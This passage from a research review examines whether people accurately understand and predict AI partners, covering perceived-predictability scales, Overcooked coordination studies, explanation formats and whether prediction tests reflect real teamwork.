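| After seeing the AI's estimates without explanations | not asked | 4.33 |
| After exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After writing down how the AI works | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After predicting the AI's estimates | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing how well they had predicted | 3.73 | 3.64 |

Writing an explanation lowered the ratings significantly only in the moderated study, where people spent an average of 10.9 minutes on it, compared with 6.7 online. People in the moderated study had also spent more than twice as long exploring the AI beforehand. Chromik and colleagues conclude that explaining something to themselves helps people judge their understanding only if they are willing to put in the effort.

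The prediction test had eight questions. In six, participants chose which fifth of the scale, such as 0–20%, the AI's estimate would fall in. In the other two, they picked the highest- or lowest-risk applicant out of three. Participants averaged 2.85 correct answers with a moderator and 2.66 online, while guessing would have averaged just under two. Yet taking the test did not significantly change their ratings in either study, so people can evidently get most of their predictions wrong without noticing.

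Their ratings fell only when they saw their results. Online, 67% of participants lowered their rating at this point, and the average ended up lower than before they saw any explanations. This differs from the original illusion, in which people become less sure after trying to explain something. Someone who learns that they got three of eight answers right has new information and can reasonably lower their rating. The drop suggests that participants had expected to do better, although the researchers did not ask them to predict their scores. Neither study had a comparison group that repeated the ratings without doing the tasks, so repetition could also explain some of the earlier changes.

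Six of the moderated participants thought aloud, and their remarks suggest how the overconfidence arises. They all realised that the facts interacted, but often misjudged how much. To remember what they had seen, they made up short rules, such as "self-employed people in rural areas are high risk", and missed that another fact, such as gender, had also affected those cases. Such a rule can feel like an understanding of the whole system even though it comes from only a few applicants.

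### A scale for perceived predictability

Chromik and colleagues asked people about their understanding in general, while Schuff and colleagues developed a questionnaire that asks specifically whether people feel able to predict a system. They began with 60 statements and reduced them to six using expert reviews, interviews with online workers and a trial with 200 people. Respondents rate each statement from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 7 ("strongly agree"), and their score is the average.

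The six statements cover three facets, with two statements for each:

| Facet | What it concerns | Sample statement |
|---|---|---|
| Epistemic | Whether the person has seen enough of the system | "I observed enough system responses to predict how the system behaves." |
| Aleatory | Whether the system is consistent | "There is a consistent pattern in the system's behavior." |
| Effective | Whether the person feels able to predict it overall | "I can tell which responses the system will likely give." |

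The names come from the theory of uncertainty, in which epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing something that one could find out, and aleatory uncertainty comes from chance. Someone can know everything about how a die works and still be unable to predict the next roll. With an agent, a person might feel that it is consistent but that they have not seen enough of it, or that it behaves erratically even though they have seen plenty of it.

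In practice, people hardly separated the facets. In the trial, participants looked at examples of a made-up system sorting coloured shapes into classes A and B, and their scores on the three facets correlated at 0.88 to 0.90. Schuff and colleagues therefore consider the overall score sufficient for most purposes. One of the two aleatory statements, "I can tell the reasons for the system's decisions", seems more about understanding than about chance, which may have made the facets even harder to separate.

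The trial showed that the scale can detect randomness. People rated the most erratic version of the shape-sorting system about two points lower than a version with many consistent examples. Doubling the number of examples in a partly inconsistent version raised the average rating by only half a point, which was not statistically significant.

### Feeling able to predict and being able to predict

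For their main experiment, Schuff and colleagues used a simple program that labels restaurant reviews as positive or negative. It looks up a score for each word, adds the scores and labels the review positive if the total is above zero. Because the program does nothing else, the researchers could give explanations that were certain to be faithful.

The program's mistakes follow a pattern in how it handles negation. It treats "don't" differently from "do not", so it labels "I do not like it!" negative but "I don't like it!" positive. It also labels "Not bad!" negative. Each of the 200 participants studied 20 examples, half of which the program got wrong, and then predicted its answers to new sentences such as "I don't like this restaurant very much!" (which it labels positive). The program also gets half of the new sentences wrong, so someone who ignored the examples and gave their own reading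 of each sentence would have matched it only 50% of the time. Participants filled in the questionnaires after making their predictions.

The researchers divided participants into eight groups of 25. Six groups saw the ordinary program, either without explanations, with heat maps that highlighted the important words, or with bar charts that gave the same information. For each format, one group only read the examples, and the other could also type in their own sentences and see the program's answers. The last two groups saw no explanations and had a version of the program with medium or high random noise in its word scores.

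Participants generally felt able to predict the program, with an average questionnaire score of 5.39 out of 7. But these scores had almost no correlation with the accuracy of their predictions (r = 0.05). With 200 people, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.09 to 0.19, and even 0.19 would be weak. A researcher could not have used the questionnaires alone to identify the participants who predicted the program well.

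Noise lowered the accuracy of people's predictions by roughly 15 percentage points at the medium level and 17 at the high level, based on the coefficients of the researchers' statistical model. Some of this loss was unavoidable, since nobody can predict random noise. People should at least have noticed that the program had become less predictable, but their scores on the scale did not fall significantly.

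Schuff and colleagues suggest that, because anyone can tell whether a restaurant review is positive, participants may have mistaken their understanding of the sentences for an understanding of the program. With the coloured shapes, they had no opinion about the right answer and had to rely on what they had seen. The noise may also have been hard to spot, because only a few of the 20 examples were repeats that could have revealed contradictory answers, and even the ordinary program made so many mistakes that a few more would not have stood out.

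The evidence that noise left the feeling unchanged has two weaknesses, though. Each noisy version had only 25 participants, and the statistical model adjusted for their answers to a similar questionnaire about how transparent, understandable and predictable the program was. The two questionnaires correlated at 0.86, so if noise had lowered both, the adjustment could have hidden much of the effect.

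The form of the explanation showed the opposite pattern. People who saw heat maps felt better able to predict the program than people who saw bar charts, but they were not significantly more accurate. Among people who only read the examples, the gap in confidence was about 0.3 points. The two displays contained the same information, so the gap must come from how people read them. The experiment cannot show whether heat maps made people too confident or bar charts made them too doubtful. In Hong and Roth's experiment with GPT-4, explanations also raised people's confidence far more than their accuracy.

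Letting people try out their own sentences did not significantly improve their predictions either. A participant could have typed "I don't hate it" and "I do not hate it" to check whether contractions mattered, which a fixed list would not allow. But about a fifth of those who had this option never used it, and the others may not have known what to test.

### How can the scale predict accuracy when the two are uncorrelated?

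Schuff and colleagues also report that scores on their scale predict how accurate people are, which seems to contradict the correlation of 0.05. The two results come from different analyses. A correlation measures how well a straight line fits two quantities when everything else is ignored. The other analysis used a generalised additive model, which takes several quantities into account at once and lets each have a curved relationship with accuracy:

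accuracy = constant + f₁(perceived predictability) + f₂(trust) + f₃(time taken) + …

The computer estimates the shape of each curve f from the data. The full model also included the type of explanation, the level of noise and participants' other ratings. In this model, people who felt better able to predict the program were moderately more accurate (p = .01), while those who trusted it more were less accurate (p < .01).

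The effect can disappear from the simple correlation because people who felt able to predict the program also tended to trust it (r = 0.56). An example with invented numbers shows how the two relationships can cancel out. Suppose 100 people feel able to predict a system and 100 do not:

| | Accuracy with low trust | Accuracy with high trust | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feel able to predict | 70% (25 people) | 60% (75 people) | 62.5% |
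| Do not feel able to predict | 65% (75 people) | 55% (25 people) | 62.5% |

Among people with the same level of trust, those who feel able to predict the system are 5 points more accurate. But most of them also have high trust, which is associated with 10 points lower accuracy, so people who feel able to predict the system and people who don't are equally accurate on average.

A researcher using the scale this way would also need to measure trust, and would still learn only a little about any one person. The finding also needs confirming. When Schuff and colleagues reversed the model, using accuracy to predict people's scores on the scale, the relationship was not significant (p = .14). If both models had fitted straight lines with the same control variables, they would have given the same p-value, so the result depends on how the models fit their curves.

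People who trusted the program may have predicted it less well because they expected it to be right. They would predict, for example, that it labels "I don't like this restaurant very much!" negative. Expecting correct answers is a poor strategy for predicting a program that misjudges half the sentences. Failing to notice the mistakes in the examples may also have led people both to trust the program more and to predict it less well. The relationship might be different for a system that is usually right, since expecting correct answers would usually lead to correct predictions.

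People who took longer over their predictions were somewhat more accurate. People who said they enjoy thinking hard felt better able to predict the program, but their predictions were not significantly more accurate.

### Rating an AI partner in Overcooked

Many experiments on cooperation between people and AI use versions of the video game Overcooked, in which two chefs share a kitchen and try to serve as many dishes as possible. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023) write in *Tackling Cooperative Incompatibility for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* that earlier work with unfamiliar AI partners focused on game scores and paid little attention to players' opinions. They added questionnaires to their own study for this reason, but did not ask players to predict what their partner would do.

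Each of the 130 players played ten one-minute games, two in each of five kitchens. One partner was COLE, the researchers' own agent, and the other was one of four agents trained by existing methods. After each game, players rated three statements from 1 to 7, including "I understand the agent's intentions".

COLE did well in most kitchens, but in a small ring-shaped one called Coordination Ring, players rated an agent called MEP slightly higher. There, chefs carry ingredients from one corner to pots in the opposite corner, and two chefs cannot stand on the same spot. Li and colleagues saw in recordings of the games that MEP always went round anticlockwise, so players could easily learn to fit in with it. COLE changed its route to suit the situation, which could lead to more collisions. Li and colleagues argue that MEP's fixed route gave players a misleading sense that they understood its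 intentions and that it was contributing more.

This explanation is possible, but players may also have been right. A player who has learned that MEP always goes anticlockwise knows something true and useful, and could probably predict its next few steps. They may not know why it takes that route, but most good functional models also leave out the reasons for behaviour. Whether such a player "understands its intentions" depends on what they take that phrase to mean. MEP also earned slightly higher game scores than COLE in this kitchen, so some players may have given a higher rating to the partner they did better with.

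The final questionnaire raises the same doubt. Players said which of their two partners had cooperated more fluently, which they preferred and which they had understood better. On a scale where 0.5 means no preference and 1 means a strong preference for COLE, COLE scored 0.87 for fluency, 0.88 for preference and 0.80 for understanding against an agent trained only with copies of itself. Against MEP, the scores were 0.60, 0.68 and 0.61. Ranking COLE's four rivals by the size of its lead over them gives the same order on all three questions. Players may have understood the more fluent partners better, or they may have formed one general impression and used it to answer every question, as people may have done when they rated the more natural-sounding version of GPT-5 in the tangram game.

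A later experiment suggests that players' sense of understanding can change without any clear effect on their results. In this study, 68 people made burgers in a similar kitchen with an agent based on GPT-4o mini. In some games, the agent reasoned about what the player was thinking and planning. *Mutual Theory of Mind in Human-AI Collaboration* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that this improved players' understanding of the agent and their feeling that it understood them, but did not significantly change how well the team performed. Players relied more on the agent's actions than on its messages, and tended to believe it understood them when it coordinated its actions with theirs. An agent that is easy to work with could give that impression even if players couldn't predict what it would do next.

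### When is a rating still useful?

Ratings are useful for finding out how people feel about a system. Schuff and colleagues compare perceived predictability with perceived learning in a 2019 experiment, where students in active classes learned more than students in lectures but felt they had learned less. A test alone would have shown that the active classes worked, but not why students might resist them. Likewise, people might keep avoiding an AI partner after an update makes it easier to predict, because they don't feel any more able to predict it. To detect this problem, researchers need both ratings and a test of people's predictions.

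A higher rating isn't always better, either. Some of the people Schuff and colleagues interviewed liked a little unpredictability. One wrote that if an AI is too predictable, "I wonder what the point of having it is". A user who gives a game opponent or a writing assistant a low rating may enjoy its unpredictability.

The main limitation is that an overall rating has no right answer. Nobody can say whether a person who predicts 70% of an agent's moves should rate themselves 4 or 6 out of 7. It would help to ask people how many of their predictions they think were right, because researchers could compare this number with their actual score. Chromik and colleagues could have measured their participants' overconfidence directly by asking this just before revealing the results.

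Asking how confident people are in each prediction gives more detail than a single overall rating. Suppose players D and E both predict 14 of an agent's 20 moves correctly and both rate their understanding as 5 out of 7. Player D was 90% sure of ten predictions and got nine of them right, and was 50% sure of the other ten and got five right. Player E was 70% sure every time. Both are well calibrated, but only D can tell which predictions are reliable, and so can act on the ten firm ones and be careful with the rest. D's confidence ratings also have a better Brier score, 0.17 compared with 0.21 for E (lower is better).

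Chromik and colleagues collected a confidence rating for each prediction, on a scale from "very unconfident" to "very confident". The online participants were more confident on average than the moderated ones, although their predictions were further from the AI's estimates. These ratings can show that one group is more confident than another, but not how overconfident either group is, because a word such as "confident" doesn't correspond to a particular chance of being right. Confidence given as a percentage can be compared with how often people are right, provided that they make enough predictions at each level of confidence to measure their accuracy reliably.

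In Overcooked, a researcher could pause the game a few times as the agent leaves the pots, and ask the player which way it will go and how sure they are. A player who has understood MEP in the ring-shaped kitchen should say "anticlockwise" with near certainty. COLE varies its route, so a player who knows it well might be only 60% sure and be right 60% of the time. That player might rate COLE as hard to understand, yet have a more accurate mental model of it than someone who is 95% sure of every turn.

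## Do people who predict their AI partner better work with it better?

Researchers test people's mental models of AI partners largely because they expect accurate models to improve teamwork. Someone who can predict a partner should be able to give it the work it does well, keep out of its way and override it when it is about to make a mistake. In Overcooked, for example, a player who knows the other chef is heading for the left pot can take the right one.

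Accurate beliefs help only if people act on them, and they seem to. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) tested 240 people who used a simulated AI for grammar checking, travel planning and questions about pictures. The AI's accuracy differed between tasks. Whether people accepted its answers depended mainly on how accurate they believed it was. Their beliefs moved in the right direction, but only about half as far as the evidence justified, so someone who should have raised an estimate from 60% to 70% would typically have raised it to about 65%.

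It is harder to show that more accurate beliefs about an AI partner lead to better results. Researchers have tested this by looking for correlations between beliefs and results, teaching people about an agent before they work with it, and making agents easier to predict.

### Are good predictors good partners?

Winners at Passcode had somewhat more accurate beliefs about WordBot than losers did, but winning may have shaped their beliefs. Riedl and Weidmann (2025), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, analysed a larger dataset of 667 people who solved reasoning problems with and without a language model. They separately estimated each person's ability to solve problems alone and with AI. People who were better at inferring and adapting to others' perspectives did better with the AI but no better alone, so general cleverness cannot easily explain their advantage.

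According to Northeastern University, where Riedl works, some participants opened by asking the chatbot to help with "this question" without telling it what the question was. Others said they were bad at maths and asked for an explanation a 12-year-old could follow.

These examples concern what the AI needs to be told, not what it will do. A person could write clear messages to any partner without knowing where this one fails. People with strong perspective-taking skills may also differ from others in patience or effort. To find out whether knowing about an agent improves teamwork, researchers need to change what people know about it.

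### Teaching people about their partner

In *Model Cards for AI Teammates*, Bowers, Agbeyibor and colleagues (2025) had 60 people each fly a simulated surveillance aircraft alongside one flown by a rule-based AI agent. Each pair had four minutes to find out which targets on a map were hostile and what weapons the hostile ones had. Identifying a weapon meant flying within its range, so it made sense to give this job to the agent, whose aircraft withstood damage better.

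One group of 20 read a six-page document about the agent's path planning, decision rules, strengths and weaknesses. Another group flew a practice round with the agent, and a control group learned only how to give it commands. Everyone then played four rounds and took a three-question quiz about what the agent would do in particular situations.

| | Control | Read the document | Practised with the agent |
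|---|---|---|---|
| Average score per round | 1,275 | 1,287 | 1,295 |
| Standard deviation of scores | 236 | 140 | 253 |
| Quiz answers correct, out of 3 | 1.50 | 1.85 | 1.84 |

Neither the game scores nor the quiz results differed significantly. The largest gap in average scores was 20 points, which a team could earn by identifying two more targets.

The two prepared groups sent the agent to identify weapons more often than the control group did (p = .021), especially in the first two rounds. The control group began to adopt the same strategy later, so preparation mainly helped people discover it sooner.

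The scoring rules partly explain why this head start did not raise scores. A player who stayed out of danger kept 700 points for health, and the team could earn about 600 more by identifying every target. To score much above 1,300, the team had to finish early, which was possible only if the person also took the risk of identifying weapons. Many people who had read the document used what they had correctly learned about the agent to leave all the danger to it, which limited the team to about 1,300. The riskier plan often failed, though, so their caution was not unreasonable.

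The experiment is also a weak test of whether prediction helps, because preparation barely improved people's predictions. If all the quiz questions had two possible answers, as the published example does, guessing would have averaged 1.5, which is what the control group scored after four rounds with the agent. One question was whether the agent would favour a quarter of the map with six more targets than the others. The agent's rule required a lead of at least seven, but only 45% of those who had read the document answered correctly. Most participants said the agent's formulas were too complex to use during play.

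In *Impact of Team Models in Hierarchical Human-Agent Decision-Making Teams*, Narayanan and Feigh (2025) told people something more directly useful, the source of their partners' mistakes. The 80 participants decided where to place food and a generator in a storm-struck city. Two AI agents each suggested a location for one of these, and each was right half the time. The agents also combined data on flooding and no-go areas into maps. For half the participants, the two agents' maps conflicted, so a correct version was available for comparison. For the others, both agents showed the same map, which was wrong in six of the 12 tasks.

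Half the participants in each condition received a briefing on how the agents processed information and how this affected the maps. People without the briefing made better decisions on average when the maps conflicted (p < .01), but the briefing made no significant difference when the maps matched (p = .84). Briefed participants decided faster and consulted the data less. They also accepted more of the agents' suggestions, but were no better at telling good suggestions from bad ones.

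Narayanan and Feigh suggest that conflicting maps made the unbriefed participants more vigilant, while the briefing gave the others an initial "illusion of understanding". If so, information about a partner can harm performance by making people check its work less. The researchers also point out that briefed participants improved significantly over the 12 tasks and unbriefed ones did not. But scores rose by about 1.0 points per task in the briefed group and about 0.6 in the unbriefed group, and a difference this small could easily be due to chance. The researchers did not test whether the briefing helped people predict the agents' errors, so some participants may not have absorbed it.

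He, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Interaction of Thoughts*, found a clearer benefit when they combined knowledge of the AI with a new division of labour. A person and an AI labelled images together and negotiated how to group them and who should handle each group, based on how well each performed. The negotiation made the teams significantly faster and more accurate, and people came to understand the AI's abilities better. However, it also produced a plan for sharing the work, which could have helped even someone who had learned little about the AI.

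### Making the partner easier to predict

Developers can also change what people see of the agent, rather than how they train people. In Marvin's game, workers earned more when the AI's errors followed a simpler rule. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Utility of External Agent Intention Predictor for Human-AI Coordination*, left the agents unchanged. They trained a separate program to predict an Overcooked agent's next three actions and showed people these predictions on the screen as arrows and icons.

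The 87 players were split into three groups, which got trained forecasts, random forecasts or none. Each player played ten 80-second games, one with each of two agents in each of five kitchens. One agent had trained only with copies of itself. The other had trained with varied partners, which made it more cooperative.

The trained forecasts significantly raised scores in four of the five kitchens and helped with both agents. Random forecasts did not help, so the benefit came from the information in the trained forecasts and not just from having arrows on the screen.

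In the fifth kitchen, Clear Division, the forecasts made no significant difference. One player can fill the pots while the other serves the soup, and their routes hardly cross. The forecasts were right for 78% of one agent's actions and 83% of the other's, so poor accuracy does not explain the result. In another kitchen, where several plans could work, the forecasts for the self-trained agent were right only 60% of the time, yet players still did better with them. How much a forecast helps seems to depend heavily on whether the partners can get in each other's way.

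Players who saw the trained forecasts also felt better able to predict the agent, but Wang and colleagues did not test the players' own predictions or remove the arrows to see what they had learned. Their experiment is good evidence that knowing a partner's next moves helps in a crowded kitchen, but weaker evidence about whether people can gain the same advantage from a mental model built through experience.

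An agent can also act in ways that make its purpose easier to infer. Yu, Kasumba and colleagues (2024), in *On the Utility of Accounting for Human Beliefs about AI Intention*, studied a game in which a person and an agent each walk to one of two goals. They score only if they choose matching goals, such as two stars, and they cannot talk. The person therefore has to work out the agent's goal from its moves. Yu and colleagues model this as Bayesian inference:

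belief in goal g after the moves ∝ λ(g) × Π π(aᵢ | sᵢ, g)

Here λ(g) is how likely the person thought goal g was at the start, and π(aᵢ | sᵢ, g) is how likely they think an agent with that goal would be to make move aᵢ in situation sᵢ. Π means the probabilities for all the moves are multiplied together.

Suppose a person at first thinks the agent is equally likely to be heading for the star or the triangle. The agent moves up, which the person would expect 80% of the time if it were heading for the star and 40% of the time if it were heading for the triangle. The person's belief in the star rises to 0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.4), or 67%. A second such move raises it to 80%. A move that is equally likely under either goal would leave the belief unchanged, so an agent designed to make its goal clear should avoid such moves early on.

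Yu and colleagues tested this by showing 300 people four to eight of an agent's moves and asking them to identify its goal. With two agents that were not designed to reveal their goals, people were right only about 55% to 60% of the time, little better than guessing. One of these agents always took the shortest route, so efficient behaviour can be hard to interpret. People did significantly better with agents trained with extra reward for revealing their goals. They did best when the training assumed that observers expect an agent to move as people do, rather than always take the shortest route.

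Another 400 people played the game, each with one of five agents. The most successful agent had trained with simulated partners that tried to infer its goal. It outperformed an agent whose training used a model of human behaviour that did not include this inference (p < .0001). However, it was not one of the agents from the observation experiment, and nobody asked the players to name its goal as they played. It may have done better because people understood it, or because it was better at predicting what they would do.

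Simulations suggest that the agent trained with inference has an advantage only when its partner infers its goal. With partners who did, it scored 0.77, compared with 0.66 for the agent trained without inference. With partners who didn't, it scored 0.58 and the other agent scored 0.63. Designing an agent for people who try to infer its goal can therefore make it perform worse with people who don't.

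Robotics researchers similarly distinguish predictable motion from legible motion. According to *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025), predictable motion is what an observer who already knew the robot's goal would expect, while legible motion lets an observer work out the goal early. For example, a robot arm reaching for the left of two cups might make its motion more legible by first swinging further left than necessary. The path is longer, but a person can see sooner which cup is free. *Differences of Human Perceptions of a Robot Moving* (2020) describes an earlier experiment in which people and a robot worked together more fluently when the robot's motion was legible than when it was merely predictable.

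Legible motion can also show people that a robot has inferred their goal. In *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026), people shared control with a robot that tried to work out what they wanted to do. Motion that revealed the goal it had inferred reduced their effort by 27% in physical tests, apparently because they could hand over control sooner.

Showing people what an agent believes does not always improve results. Amitai, Mirsky and Amir (2025), in *Gap the (Theory of) Mind*, analysed games in which 279 people each walked to one of four stations while an AI partner tried to infer which one and bring the right tool. Some players could always see which stations the AI still considered possible, some could see this by pressing a button, and others could not see it. The three groups did not differ significantly in number of steps (p = .97), time taken (p = .93) or satisfaction (p = .11).

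In written comments, 49% of those who always saw the AI's guesses described deliberately trying to influence it. They may have gained little from this because players could help the AI without seeing its guesses, by taking a route that ruled out the other stations. The arrows in Overcooked showed players where their partner was going, which was harder for them to control.

### Do prediction tests carry over to real decisions?

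In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) object to using prediction as a substitute for measuring teamwork. A prediction test forces people to think about the AI, but people making their own decisions can ignore its explanation or accept its advice without much thought. An explanation that helps people predict the AI may therefore go unused when they make decisions with it.

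They compared the two tasks using photographs of meals and a simulated AI that judged whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients. The AI was right 75% of the time. It explained its answers either with four photographs of similar meals or with a list of the ingredients it had recognised. In one experiment, 183 people saw the true fat content and predicted the AI's answer. In the other, 102 people judged the fat content themselves, most of them with the AI's advice and explanations.

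| Share of correct answers | Similar meals | List of ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the AI, all meals | 64% | 64% |
| Predicting the AI when its explanation was wrong | 40% | 41% |
| Judging the meal when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Judging the meal when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

The prediction test showed no difference between the explanations, but people were significantly better at overcoming the AI's mistakes when they saw photographs of similar meals (p = .01). In one case, the AI mistook churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with sauce, and the photographs of fries made the mistake easy to spot. People's preferences were also misleading, since most of those making decisions preferred the ingredient lists, even though the lists left them worse at catching errors. Most of those making predictions preferred the photographs. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both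 experiments and got the same main results.

They also asked 11 people to think aloud while judging the meals. Eight preferred the photographs, as the people in the prediction experiment did. Thinking aloud may have made them pay more attention to the explanations, which is a reason for caution about think-aloud studies of AI partners, including those of WordBot.

These results show that a prediction test can miss a difference between explanations that matters when people use the AI. Different people did the two tasks, so the researchers could not check whether the best predictors made the best decisions, and predicting an AI well may still help people work with it. Hardly anyone seems to have learned much about the AI. Participants knew the true fat content and the AI was right 75% of the time, so they could have scored about 75% by always predicting that the AI would be right, but they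 averaged 64%.

*Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* (2022) helps make sense of the mismatch by separating three kinds of understanding: what a model will answer, what the right answer is and where the model is wrong. Predicting the AI's answer tests only the first. To override the AI, a person needs to know when it is wrong, and if they can see its answer to a yes-or-no question, this amounts to knowing the right answer. Someone who recognises churros can correct the AI without knowing how it classifies food. Even failure forecasting leaves out part of this decision, because people who forecast before seeing the AI's answer can't notice a mistake in it.

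*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) accepts that success on a prediction test may not carry over to teamwork, but defends the test as a minimum requirement. If an explanation cannot help people predict an AI in a controlled task where they have no other knowledge to rely on, it is unlikely to improve their decisions in practice. The argument is reasonable for explanations meant to teach people how an AI behaves, but less convincing for those that help people check an answer, as the photographs of fries did.

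### When is prediction unnecessary, and when is it not enough?

People have less need to predict a partner that adapts to them. In one Overcooked game, the agent that had trained with varied partners took a longer route because a person was in the way. The agent trained by playing with itself was more likely to keep going, so the person had to foresee the collision and move. The more adaptive agent scored significantly higher overall, with or without forecasts. A partner can become easier to work with even as it becomes harder to predict because its route depends on what the person does.

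Adapting does not fully replace prediction. Forecasts also improved scores with the cooperative agent. When both partners adjust at the same time, they can repeatedly block each other, as players and COLE may have done in the ring-shaped kitchen.

Correctly predicting that an AI will fail helps little if the person has no better option. When Narayanan and Feigh's two agents showed the same wrong map, participants could suspect an error but had no correct map to use instead. Someone who knows that an AI fails on a certain kind of case still needs the skill or information to handle it, or a colleague who can.

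A correct prediction can also come too late to act on. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, Overcooked ran at five steps a second, even after they slowed it down to give players more time, so a forecast of three actions covered only 0.6 seconds. At a higher speed, a player might see that the agent was about to block a corridor and still collide with the agent. He and colleagues describe a fatal road crash in which the driver did not realise that an automated car could not tell a white truck from a bright sky. Even a driver who knew this would have had to be watching the road, see the truck and brake in time.

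Stepping in also takes attention from a person's own work. Seven participants in the surveillance game gave the agent so many commands that they neglected their own aircraft. Several became overwhelmed, took heavy damage or failed the round. A player could predict every poor move the agent would make and still do worse by correcting them all than by letting some go.
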